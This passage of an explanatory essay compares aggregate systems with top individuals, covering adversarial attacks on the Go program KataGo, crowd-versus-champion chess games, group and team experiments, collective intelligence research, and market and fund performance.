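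KataGo's developers added positions from these games to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defense and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. Some of the defenses worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. They won 91% of games against the updated KataGo, 81% against a version trained over nine rounds against successive attackers, and 78% against a program with a different type of network. Most of the successful attacks were new variations on the ring attack.

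Unlike tournament players, the attackers could practise endlessly against a copy of their opponent, and KataGo did not change after losing. A human champion who lost twice in the same way would change his play. We can't tell whether champions have similar weaknesses, because nobody can practise against an unchanging copy of one. Still, Pelrine didn't need a copy once he knew the strategy, so KataGo was not reliably better than humans who had prepared for it.

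### Crowds against champions

In June 1999 Kasparov began a game on a Microsoft website against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people did, although *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that voting quickly reached only about 5,000. Four young coaches, aged 14 to 19, each recommended a move, and at least nine in ten voters saw only these recommendations. The other voters used a bulletin board, where a core of 10 to 20 people did the most respected analysis. One of the coaches, 15-year-old Irina Krush, combined their ideas with her own, and her choice won every vote from the 10th move to the 50th.

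The team, which the organisers called the World, was therefore much stronger than its average voter. Its helpers included the grandmasters Alexander Khalifman and Peter Svidler, and many of the helpers used chess programs. Kasparov also consulted assistants, and said afterwards that he had read the team's public discussions.

Kasparov won after 62 moves. Crowther blames the defeat on the voters' failure to follow the best advice at a key moment. They did narrowly reject Krush's recommendation on move 51, and several people claimed to have stuffed the ballot. Microsoft said this was impossible, but one participant then cast 5% of the votes on a later move. However, later computer analysis has shown that the game was still a draw after move 51. The losing mistake came on move 54, when the voters advanced a pawn as Krush had recommended. Another coach, 16-year-old Étienne Bacrot, had suggested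 a queen move that would have held the draw, as The Spectator's *End of The World* (2024) confirms, but the group could not tell that he was right.

Viswanathan Anand, another former world champion, had a much easier game in the autumn of 2024. Green reports in *Anand Dominates World In Historic Game* that Anand beat 68,969 players in 24 moves, although they had four coaches. On move 14 the crowd captured a pawn with its queen. The move looked natural because it also protected one of the crowd's pawns and attacked another of Anand's, but it let Anand's queen start a decisive attack on the king. Majority voting does not remove an error that most voters share, and The Spectator, which calls the choice superficial, concludes that crowds do not reliably pick good moves.

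Carlsen played White in his game against the crowd, which began on 4 April 2025 and lasted more than six weeks. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the crowd played whichever move had the most votes when time ran out. Five titled players coached the crowd in the comments: grandmaster Benjamin Bok, Dina Belenkaya, Dane Mattson, David Martinez and David Pruess. Chess.com, which hosted the game, forbids engines and other outside help in games of this kind but allows databases of opening moves. Those databases were useless here because the game used Chess960 rules, under which the back-row pieces start in one of 960 arrangements. Chess.com's preview, *Announcing*, said that Carlsen would "almost definitely" win, and by a wide margin.

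On the fifth move the crowd nearly lost a piece for nothing. About 35% voted for a bishop move that attacked Carlsen's knight, overlooking that the knight could capture something else. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that a sound knight exchange beat it by only about 700 votes. The bishop move had led the early voting, but a large effort in the comments turned the result around. Mattson, a coach who posts as Fischwitsch, describes the opening in *Magnus Vs. The World Update*. He writes that the coaches began to agree on good replies before Carlsen had moved, so that their supporters could vote early and attract others. The votes were therefore far from independent, which probably helped the crowd play better.

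On move 12 the crowd advanced a pawn to attack Carlsen's queen, a move the coaches had argued against for several turns. It received more votes than the next two choices combined. Carlsen was pleased at first, but later realised that the move was good and that he had missed the idea behind it. He told Chess.com that the crowd did not give him "a single chance" after the opening. The crowd forced a draw after 32 moves by repeating the position.

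Nobody can be sure how many of the 143,000 people at home obeyed the ban on engines, and a few hundred cheats could have decided a vote as close as the one on move five. Widespread cheating seems unlikely, though, because more than a third of the voters chose the bishop move, which any engine would have rejected at once.

Later that year, an even bigger crowd lost to a much weaker player, the popular chess broadcaster Levy Rozman. He is an International Master, one rank below grandmaster. TarjeiJS reports in *GothamChess Checkmates 225,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game* that the crowd ignored advice and made a pawn advance that gave Rozman's knight an excellent square. It recovered with a move that won the vote by 17 votes, then fell into a trap and eventually lost its queen. Mattson, who also coached this crowd, complained that the discussion could not cure the voters of "capturing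 fever".

| Year | Opponent | Size of crowd | Crowd's official help | Crowd's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Garry Kasparov | more than 50,000 | four coaches | lost in 62 moves |
| 2024 | Viswanathan Anand | 68,969 | four coaches | lost in 24 moves |
| 2024 | Hans Niemann | more than 106,000 | a choice of three suggested moves | lost |
| 2025 | Magnus Carlsen | more than 143,000 | five coaches | drew in 32 moves |
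| 2025 | Levy Rozman | 225,054 | two coaches | lost in 41 moves |

Niemann, an American grandmaster, played live against a crowd of voters at a technology conference in Lisbon. World Chess' *Historic Chess Record at Web Summit 2024* (2024) reports that the voters chose each move from three suggestions, and the event's page, *Hans Niemann vs You* (2024), calls the team "assisted by AI". A strong engine playing alone would almost certainly have beaten him, so either the suggestions were not an engine's best moves or the voters picked the wrong ones.

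### How much a single game can show

The draw with Carlsen shows that a crowd can sometimes draw with the best player in the world, and that Chess.com's confident prediction was wrong. It is weak evidence that the crowd was as good as he was, because a much weaker side could also have drawn one game. A side rated 200 points lower has an expected score of 0.24, so if it never won, it would draw 48% of its games. On the same assumption, a side rated 400 points lower would draw about 18%.

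A small chance of error on each move also makes results vary widely. A crowd with a 98% chance of avoiding a losing mistake on each move will get through 32 moves safely only 52% of the time. With a 95% chance, it will do so 19% of the time. The same crowd could therefore draw one game and lose the next without getting worse. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* quotes Craig Clawitter, a national master who voted in the Carlsen game, as saying that crowds will probably draw such matches from now on and might soon start winning. Rozman's victory a few months later counts against this, at least for crowds that do not listen to their coaches.

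The number of players also overstates the crowd's resources. The 508,000 votes in Carlsen's game come to about 16,000 per move, or one player in nine. A few coaches and active commenters did much of the thinking, as Krush and her collaborators had in 1999. Bok might have drawn by himself with 24 hours for each move. The games so far compare a crowd only with its opponent. A test of whether the crowd was better than its best member would need Bok and the crowd to play Carlsen separately, many times and under the same conditions.

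The evidence for chess engines is much stronger, because it comes from thousands of games and the engines keep their lead even with a two-pawn handicap. It shows that the best human players are far from the limit of what is possible in chess. But chess has an exact measure of success and allows unlimited practice, so the engines' lead is a poor guide to how far a machine could outperform people at work that offers neither.

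## Experiments that compare groups with individuals

The chess games against crowds could not show whether a crowd was better than its strongest member, because that member never played the same game alone. Psychologists can test this directly by giving the same problems to groups and to individuals, then comparing each group's result with both the best individual's and the average individual's.

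### A thousand questions

The experiment with the widest range of questions used a crowd whose members never spoke to each other. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to 1,000 questions, 20 in each of 50 domains. People estimated the populations of countries and the calories in a dish, named dog breeds and composers, followed a ball hidden under moving cups, and judged how likely a film was to win an Academy Award. They worked against a timer, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up. The crowd's answer was the median estimate on numerical questions and the most popular choice on multiple-choice ones.

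On a single question, the crowd was modestly better than a typical member. Its answer ranked on average at the 66th percentile of individuals for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple-choice questions. When the researchers scored all 20 questions in a domain together, the crowd's average rank rose to the 86th percentile in numerical domains and the 87th in multiple-choice domains.

Part of the rise comes from how ties were counted. If the crowd and 80% of individuals choose the right answer, they share the middle rank of that group, which is the 60th percentile. So a correct answer to an easy question cannot rank the crowd much above average. Over 20 questions, most individuals make some mistakes that the crowd avoids, which breaks the ties and raises the crowd's rank.

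The rest comes from luck. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds* (Goldstein, McAfee and Suri, 2014) describes a classroom experiment in which 56 students guessed the number of jelly beans in a jar. The jar held 850, the average guess was 871, and only one student came closer. With a second jar, the closest student would probably have been someone else. Suppose that people differed only in luck, so that each person's percentile rank on each question was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Over 20 questions, their average ranks would cluster around 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.5. A crowd at the 65th percentile on every question would then have a higher average rank than about 99% of them.

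Real people also differ in skill, and pooling questions does not help the crowd against someone who is reliably better. Simoiu and colleagues found that the crowd's average rank per question was the 62nd percentile for both retail prices and country populations. When they pooled the questions, the crowd's rank on prices rose 32 points, to about the 94th percentile, because hardly anyone was consistently good at guessing them. Its rank on populations rose only 13 points, to about the 75th percentile, because some respondents knew the subject and kept beating the crowd.

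So even in a typical domain, about one respondent in seven did at least as well as the crowd. That rules out the strong claim about breadth, which requires a system to beat everyone on the same task, for most tasks. The crowd may satisfy the weak claim, which requires it to beat each person on most tasks but lets those tasks differ from person to person, since someone who knows the populations of countries may not know dog breeds or composers. Simoiu and colleagues ranked people within each domain but not across all 50, so their percentiles do not show whether the crowd satisfies the weak claim.

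When some people are reliably better than others, a smaller crowd of the better ones can be more accurate than the full crowd. Goldstein and colleagues studied fantasy soccer, a game in which people pick imaginary teams of real English Premier League players and score points when those players do well. About 2.5 million people took part in the 2012/13 season. Their experience and past rankings explained 23% of the variation in their scores that season. The researchers used these measures to select smaller groups in advance, and those groups made better choices than the full crowd. Many participants would have done better by copying someone with a good record.

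### Copying and agreement

Simoiu and colleagues also varied what people could see before they answered. Some saw nothing, some saw the three most recent answers, and some saw three answers from people who had said they were confident. A fourth group saw the running consensus, which was either the median so far or the three most popular choices in order. The table gives the crowd's average rank in each case, relative to individuals who had seen nothing.

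| What people saw | Numerical questions: rank (average relative error) | Multiple-choice questions: rank (share correct) | Numerical domains: rank | Multiple-choice domains: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 (0.22) | 60 (72%) | 86 | 87 |
| Three recent answers | 69 (0.17) | 60 (72%) | 88 | 85 |
| Three confident answers | 67 (0.16) | 59 (71%) | 81 | 83 |
| The running consensus | 63 (0.19) | 57 (67%) | 81 | 80 |

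Seeing the consensus lowered the crowd's rank on every measure, although the drop for numerical domains was small enough to be due to chance. Herding seems to have been the cause. The first three people to answer a question never saw anyone else's answer, so whether the crowd started well was luck. After a bad start, crowds that saw recent or confident answers recovered, while crowds that saw the consensus stayed close to the early mistake.

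The evidence of harm is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where the share of correct answers fell from 72% to 67%. On numerical questions, the crowd's average relative error was a little smaller when the consensus was shown. A few very large errors can dominate this kind of average, which may be why the two measures gave different results.

The size of a crowd's majority also predicts its accuracy better on some tasks than on others. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared the two in nine sets of data. When 40 dermatologists judged 108 skin lesions, near-unanimous diagnoses were almost always correct. When American football fans unanimously picked the winner of a game, they were right only about 70% of the time. Experts who advised fantasy football players mostly agreed with one another, yet even their large majorities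 were right only about 60% of the time. Some of these errors were unavoidable, since nobody can foresee an injury in the first quarter. Even so, someone using a crowd's answer cannot judge its reliability from the vote alone.

### Discussion before averaging

Discussion can be less harmful than showing people a running total. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, describes an experiment that Joaquin Navajas and colleagues ran at a public event in Buenos Aires. They asked 5,180 people eight numerical questions, then had them form groups of five and discuss four of the questions for a minute each. They had complete answers from 280 groups, or 1,400 people. The average of four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of all 1,400 people's original guesses. The researchers tried seven rules for combining the original guesses,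 such as taking the median or dropping extreme values, and none did as well as the groups.

One question that the groups did not discuss shows why plain averaging can fail. Rome had 134 emperors by the researchers' count, but the average guess was 19.5, presumably because people counted the famous ones they remembered. Anyone in the audience who knew the answer had almost no effect on the average.

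According to ScienceAlert, Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues (2026) later examined what useful discussions have in common, recruiting 900 people for three studies of numerical estimation. In the first, groups of four were more accurate if they broke a question into parts. To estimate the number of steps in a monument, for example, they might discuss its floors and staircases instead of trading guesses about the total. In the second, groups told to break the question into parts did better than groups told to share and combine their estimates. In the third, groups that used the method were more accurate than people who used it alone.

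The gain from the better instructions was a modest 0.26 standard deviations, according to Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*. If scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen group with those instructions would beat a randomly chosen group with the other instructions about 57% of the time. Both experiments compared groups with other groups or with averages of individuals. They show that discussion can improve on a simple average, which is a lower standard than beating the most accurate person in the group.

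### Teams against their best members

The best-known claim that teams outperform their best member comes from university courses. Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black (1989) studied 222 student teams that worked together for a term. Each student took a test alone, then the team took the same test and had to agree on its answers. The scores counted towards course grades. On average, individuals scored about 74%, the best member of each team about 83%, and the team about 90%. About 97% of the teams beat their best member.

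Watson and colleagues also studied teams that had spent more than 30 hours together with grades at stake, and the results again overwhelmingly favoured the groups. Laboratory groups usually consist of strangers who meet for an hour and have little to lose, so they may perform worse than such teams.

Tindale and Larson (1992), in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?*, disputed Michaelsen and colleagues' conclusion that their scores showed an "assembly bonus", which means that a group does better than any member and also better than any combination of its members' individual efforts. A total score over many questions cannot establish that. Suppose three students take a ten-question test and all know the first five answers. The first and second students also know question 6, the first and third know question 7, the second and third know question 8, and nobody knows the last two.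 Each student scores 7, but a majority vote scores 8, so the group beats its best member using only answers that its members already knew.

The objection is correct about the assembly bonus, but a team that gets a higher score by voting has still done better on the test than any of its members. It did so by combining their answers, though, and such a test gives no reason to expect the team to solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone.

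Puzzles give better evidence of such gains. Laughlin and colleagues (2006), in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems*, gave solvers a code in which each of ten letters stood for a different number. On each turn the solvers proposed an equation in letters, received the answer in letters, guessed what a letter stood for, and learned whether they were right. They had to crack the code in as few turns as possible. A well-chosen equation saves several turns. For instance, if the numbers are 0 to 9, adding all ten letters gives 45, so the answer reveals the letters for 4 and 5.

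Groups of three, four and five used more complex equations and needed fewer turns than the best of the same number of people working alone. These three group sizes did not differ from one another. Groups of two did no better than two separate people, as Scientific American reported at the time. Wiley and Jensen's *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (2006) found the same advantage for groups of three on puzzles in which letters replace the digits of a sum.

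These puzzles suit groups unusually well. Once somebody notices that the letters must add up to 45, the others can check it in seconds, so the group adopts a good idea even if a shy or junior member suggests it. The researchers also counted turns rather than working time. A group of three uses three people's time on every turn, so a fair comparison by working time would give the best individual three times as long to think.

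Results differ on other problems, even ones that look similar. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four and sets of four people working alone tried to work out a hidden rule from examples. The groups matched the best individual at rejecting ideas that the examples had already ruled out, but only the second-best at finding the correct rule. Showing colleagues that a rule is wrong is easier than convincing them that it is right, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it.

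### Complexity and the kind of task

In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) compared groups with individuals on one kind of task, varying only its difficulty. Participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued some rooms more than others, and participants also had to follow constraints, such as a rule that two particular students must not share. Adding students, rooms and constraints makes the task more complex because each choice affects more of the others. Participants first worked alone and later in groups of three that communicated by text chat, as described in *Empirica*, an article on the software used to run the experiment.

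On complex versions, but not on simple ones, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one. Efficiency is the quality of the solution relative to the time taken. According to an article by CSSLab, the researchers' own laboratory, groups gained speed but lost some solution quality. That might be an improvement for a hospital in a hurry, but not for an engineer who has plenty of time and needs the best possible design.

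The effect may also depend on the setting. *Better together?* (Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues, 2026) adapted the same task for an online experiment in which group members could see and talk to each other. The simple version had two constraints and 4,096 ways to place six students in four rooms. The complex version had eight constraints and about 1.7 million ways to place eight students in six rooms. Collaboration helped on the simple version and hurt on the complex one, the opposite of the earlier pattern.

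This is weak evidence against the earlier result. Nederhand and colleagues planned for 152 participants but got usable results from only 85, and each group condition had only 21 people in seven groups. They also compared groups with individuals in general, not with the best individuals. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that complexity always makes groups better.

A much larger experiment varied the task as well as its complexity. Hu and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, rated 102 tasks from earlier research on 24 features, such as whether a task involves planning or has an answer that others can verify. They then chose 20 very different tasks, made three levels of complexity for each, and had 1,231 people work alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, groups did from three times worse to 60% better than the best individual working alone.

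Hu and colleagues could partly predict results for tasks that were not used to build their model, and did so more accurately than older task classifications could. No single feature of a task was enough to predict the result, because the features interact. On creative tasks, for example, a group's advantage depended on whether its members could verify an answer objectively. This is the most direct evidence on breadth for groups whose members talk to each other, because it applies the same comparison to many kinds of task. A small group of strangers has no general advantage over the best individual, since it does better on some tasks and much worse on others.

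### Knowledge that members fail to combine

Groups should do best when each member knows something that the others do not. Psychologists test this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which all the facts together point to one answer but the facts that most members know point to another. Tausczik and Boons (2018), in *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds*, gave such a task to 13 online crowds of about 30 people each. Each crowd had to choose the best of four job candidates from the results of 18 skill tests, but each member saw the results of only nine.

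In one member's nine test results, candidate C had five more strengths than weaknesses, and candidate A had only one more. Across all 18 tests, A had five more and C only two. Anyone with the complete results could have found the right candidate by counting, but the crowds rarely assembled them. About 62% of their messages discussed whom to choose, while only 3% contained a specific test result. On average, members started proposing a decision four and a half minutes before anyone shared a specific result. Combining the members' individual final choices, instead of using the discussion's outcome, produced moderately good answers.

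A group can also fail to use an expert who has the whole answer. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, note that the most influential member of a discussion is not always the most accurate, because status and confidence also bring influence. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) reports a similar failure in teams of AI agents that attempted tasks from this branch of psychology. The teams consistently did worse than the expert agent did alone, whether the researchers gave the key information to one agent or spread it among several. Some teams did worse even though they knew which agents were the experts.

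### A general ability of groups

Groups might still differ in general ability, as individuals do. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley, Christopher Chabris and colleagues reported a similar factor for groups. They studied 699 people working in groups of two to five on tasks such as brainstorming, visual puzzles and planning a shopping trip.

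In the first of the two studies, which used 40 groups of three, one factor accounted for 43% of the variance in scores on five tasks. It also predicted how well the groups then played checkers against a computer. Across both studies, the factor was only weakly correlated with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with the intelligence of the group's most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher on the factor when their members were good at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking fairly evenly.

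The 43% figure can make the task scores seem more closely related than they are. If every pair of scores on five tasks has a correlation of r, the first factor accounts for (1 + 4r)/5 of the variance. That is 20% when r is zero and 43% when r is about 0.29. At that correlation, groups' scores on one task explain only about 8% of the variation in their scores on another.

In 2017, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the data from this and later studies. They argued that the supposed general factor explained little of the variation in scores on many of the tasks. They also used simulations to show that a few groups that made hardly any effort could produce correlations of this kind, because they would do badly at every task.

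Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and reported that how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. The larger sample makes it unlikely that the original correlations, found in 40 groups, were due to chance. It does less to address the point about effort, because groups whose members were willing to try hard would also appear to work together well.

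Even if the factor is real, it ranks groups only against other groups. A group in the top 1% on collective intelligence outperforms most groups of its size across many tasks, but it might still do worse than its best member on each of them.

### The best in the room and the best alive

In the experiments where teams beat their best member, that member was the best of a handful of students or paid volunteers. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of three random people is on average only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six about 1.3. Suppose a team of three performs as well as a person two standard deviations above the mean. The team will beat its best member 93% of the time, but about one person in 44, or some 180 million people worldwide, could beat the team alone.

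The teams in Michaelsen's courses averaged about 90% on tests that their teacher had probably written and could presumably have answered almost perfectly. Laughlin and colleagues did not compare their groups of three with an expert codebreaker. To show that a team is superhuman at a task, an experimenter would have to compare it with the world's best performer, and probably recruit several people close to that level for the team. Such a team might still have an advantage, because even experts miss things that a colleague can point out, but the advantage might be smaller because people who have mastered the same task have less to teach each other.

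These experiments also leave out the work at which large groups are most likely to excel. Psychologists comparing a team with an individual have to choose a task that one person can finish alone, usually within an hour or so. They can't compare the two at designing an airliner, because the individual would never finish.

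## Markets and forecasting records

An expert's vote counts no more than anyone else's, and in a discussion she may fail to persuade the others. In a market she can bet more money than they do, so her opinion can move the price even if nobody recognises her as an expert. Market prices should therefore avoid some of the errors that voting crowds make. They are also easy to test, because anyone who can reliably forecast better than the market can make money by trading and will have a record to show.

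### How private knowledge enters a price

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50, and an analyst who has visited its new factory concludes that they are worth $60. She starts buying. Once she has bought from everyone willing to sell at $50, she has to pay $51, then $52. Other traders notice the rise, suspect that somebody has good news, and raise their own offers. She stops when the price is too close to $60 to justify the risk. If the price is then $58, someone who has never heard of the factory can learn most of what she found out about the shares' value by looking at the price. Traders who are usually wrong lose money, so they have less influence on later prices.

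In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) argued that an economy depends on prices because nobody has all the facts needed to run it. A shipper knows which steamer is sailing half empty, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Such facts change daily, and a central planner's statistics would lose them by lumping together things that differ in place and quality.

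Hayek used tin as an example. If a mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, its price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin and switch to substitutes, which makes the substitutes more expensive, so their users economise too. Hardly any of these people need to know why tin became scarce. Hayek conceded that the adjustments are never perfect, but he thought it a marvel that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

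If Hayek was right, no individual, however intelligent, could allocate tin as well as the market does, because the hard part is collecting the facts, not reasoning from them. This is a good argument that an aggregate system can be superhuman at a very large task, but it is not a measurement, and most tests of price accuracy come from financial markets.

### Why some errors must remain

Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market price cannot reflect all information if information costs money to gather. If it did, nobody could recover the cost of research, so people would stop doing it. The price would then reflect no research, and the first person to do some would make a profit. The only stable outcome is a price with errors just large enough that the profit from trading on them covers the cost of finding them.

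In their model, a share pays θ + ε. A trader can learn θ in advance by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay see only the price. A high price may mean that θ is high, or just that few shares happen to be on sale, so the price reveals θ imperfectly. As more traders pay, the price follows θ more closely, which makes knowing θ less valuable. Traders go on buying information until those who have it are no better off, after its cost, than those who don't. If some traders pay and others do not, the squared correlation between the price and θ is then

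ρ² = 1 − (e^(2ac) − 1)/n,

where a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Suppose that θ and ε vary equally, so n = 1. If 2ac is 0.1, the price reflects about 89% of the variation in θ. If information costs twice as much, it reflects about 78%. The figure approaches 100% only as the cost approaches zero.

Random buying and selling makes the price less informative at first, but it also makes research more profitable, so more traders pay for information until the two effects cancel out. Random trading therefore does not appear in the formula, and a market with many careless traders can still have a fairly accurate price.

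Such a price cannot be efficient, in Yudkowsky's sense, relative to everyone, because the people who do the research must be able to foresee some of its errors. The model gives no estimate of how many people can do this in a real market, or how much they gain.

### Professional investors against an index

The S&P 500 is an index of about 500 large American companies, weighted by their market value. A fund can copy it without anyone judging the individual companies. Active managers, who choose shares themselves, should beat it if they can foresee errors in prices.

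*SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% of active funds investing in large American companies did worse than the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026. In 2025 the figure was 79%. Other kinds of fund had very different results.

| Type of fund | Share that trailed its index, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Large US companies | 67% |
| Medium-sized US companies | 74% |
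| Small US companies | 69% |
| Global shares | 53% |
| International shares | 49% |
| Emerging markets | 38% |
| Small international companies | 35% |
| General government bonds | 77% |

Funds that held small international companies may owe little of their success to foresight. The index they are measured against rose only 6%, less than the index of larger international companies, so a manager could beat it by also holding some larger companies. Active funds do much worse over long periods. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 95% of American share funds trailed a broad index over the 20 years to 2025. Among funds specialising in large, fast-growing American companies, fewer than 1% outperformed over two decades and 66% closed, according to InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive*.

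S&P Dow Jones Indices, which publishes the SPIVA scorecard, earns money when funds track its indices. CXO Advisory describes a draft paper from May 2026 in which Martijn Cremers, Jon Fulkerson and Timothy Riley argue that the scorecard understates active funds' performance. The scorecard counts every fund that closes as a failure, even if it was ahead at the time, and gives small funds the same weight as large ones.

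Most active money would trail the index even if market prices were poor estimates, because all investors together own the whole market. If those who copy the index earn the market's return, the rest must also earn it on average, before costs. When the market returns 10% and active management costs 1%, the average actively managed dollar earns 9%.

According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*, 67% of the large-company accounts that managers ran for institutions trailed the S&P 500 in 2025, even before fees. But if a few giant companies produce most of an index's gain, any portfolio that holds a smaller share of them than the index does will probably trail it, so most managers can trail the index without lacking skill.

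### Luck and skill

A better test is whether the same managers keep winning. *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues, followed 334 large-company funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed in the top half in each of the next four years. If each fund had a 50% chance each year, about 21 (6.25%) would be expected to do so. Ganti and colleagues take this as evidence that success is usually luck.

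Their other figures make that conclusion less certain. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there for the next two years, about twice the 25% that chance would produce. Almost half of the large-company funds in the worst quarter from 2019 to 2022 moved to the best quarter over the following three years, which is also more than chance would produce. Funds with similar styles probably rise and fall together as the kind of company they invest in goes in and out of favour, which can create or end a winning streak without any change in skill.

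Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, compared each fund with a passive mix of similar investments. A fund's alpha is the average difference between its return and that of the mix. Fama and French then simulated 10,000 histories by drawing months at random from the real record for January 1984 to September 2006, after adjusting the returns so that every fund's true alpha was zero. The simulated funds had the usual ups and downs, but any success was luck. If the real funds had more extreme results than the simulated ones, some managers must have been unusually good or bad.

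After fees, very few funds did better than would be expected from luck, and active funds as a whole lost about 0.8% to 1% a year relative to the passive mix. Before fees, Fama and French found signs of skill. The results fitted a bell curve of true alphas with a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year. On that curve, about one fund in six has an alpha above 1.25 points, and about one in 44 above 2.5. So some professionals can foresee errors in share prices, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument requires, but few can foresee them well enough to cover their fees.

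### The Medallion fund

Luck cannot explain the Medallion fund's record. The fund is run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded, and it trades automatically using statistical patterns. Its returns from 1988 to 2023 averaged almost 40% a year after very high fees (Fortune, 2024). *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) reports that the fund averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and had no losing years.

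The finance professor Bradford Cornell, who said he had never seen anything like those returns, calculated that they would have turned $100 invested in 1988 into almost $400 million by the end of 2018. The same amount in the American stock market would have grown to $1,910. Even an investor who knew in advance each month whether shares would beat Treasury bills, and always held the better of the two, would have ended with about $331,000.

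Medallion's advantage on each trade seems to be tiny. Robert Mercer, who used to help run the firm, reportedly told a friend that it was right 50.75% of the time. At that rate, a $1 bet at even odds earns 1.5 cents on average. Over 100 bets, the expected gain is $1.50 with a standard deviation of about $10, so the result is mostly luck. Over a million independent bets, the expected gain is $15,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, so a loss is practically impossible. According to Gregory Zuckerman, who wrote a book about Simons, such steady profits also let the fund borrow heavily and cheaply, which multiplies the return on its own money.

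Mercer's figure, if accurate, is also evidence of how good market prices are. It would mean that one of the most successful trading firms in history correctly predicted their direction only slightly more than half the time.

The fund also could not have grown at that rate for long. According to Fortune, it stopped accepting new money from clients in 1993, removed outside investors in 2005, and pays out its profits to stay small. Whyte reports that it stayed at about $10 billion from 2010 to 2018. Reinvesting $10 billion at 66% a year would produce about $1.6 trillion after ten years and $250 trillion after twenty, more than all the world's listed companies are worth. Long before then, the fund's own purchases would have pushed prices up and removed the pricing errors it exploited. Renaissance's larger funds, which accept outside money and use other strategies, gained 8.5% and 3.2% in 2018,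 when Medallion gained 76%.

Medallion is the work of many people and their software, so it is a case of one aggregate system beating another. Institutional Investor's *Renaissance Continues to Surge* reports that the firm behind it has about 300 employees, including 90 with doctorates in mathematics, physics, computer science and related subjects. Their software trades far more often than any person could.

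Warren Buffett is a stronger candidate for an individual who beat the market. Shares in his company, Berkshire Hathaway, gained an average of 19.9% a year from 1965 to 2024, compared with 10.4% for the S&P 500. *Buffett's Alpha* (Frazzini, Kabiller and Pedersen, 2018) concluded that he did it by using cheap borrowed money to buy safe, inexpensive, high-quality companies. Buffett also bought whole businesses and chose who ran them, so his record does not come only from judging prices. Still, sixty years of such returns are hard to attribute to luck. People with inside information can also beat a share price, which is why trading on it is usually illegal. Liquid markets therefore don't beat every individual, but they beat nearly everyone who relies on public information.

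### Orange juice and the Challenger accident

Share prices can contain information about many subjects, because a trader can profit from any fact that affects what a share is worth.

Richard Roll's *Orange Juice and Weather* (1984) is the best-known example. Almost all American orange juice concentrate came from a small part of central Florida, where a freeze could ruin the crop. Roll compared the prices of orange juice futures (contracts to buy or sell concentrate at a later date) with the National Weather Service's forecasts. When the price rose during the day, that night's minimum temperature tended to be lower than forecast. The price therefore contained information that the forecasters had not used.

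Roll did not show that traders were better forecasters than meteorologists, because traders could read the official forecast and add whatever else they knew. Their prices helped to predict only one kind of error in that forecast. He also found that weather explained just a few percent of the movement in futures prices, and he could not explain the rest. In 2007, Jacob Boudoukh and colleagues pointed out that a degree more or less hardly matters on a warm night but can destroy oranges near freezing. A model that allowed for this explained about half of the variation in returns. Although the juice price was not a weather forecast, it was thus a better guide to the crop than Roll's figures suggested.

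Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin (2003) studied a much rarer event, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market*. The shuttle broke apart at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986, and the news reached traders within minutes. They sold shares in all four of the shuttle's main contractors: Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Rockwell and Morton Thiokol. So many people wanted to sell Thiokol that the New York Stock Exchange paused trading in it. Thiokol closed down almost 12%, and the other three closed down about 2% to 3%. In June a presidential commission concluded that a seal in one of Thiokol's booster rockets had failed.

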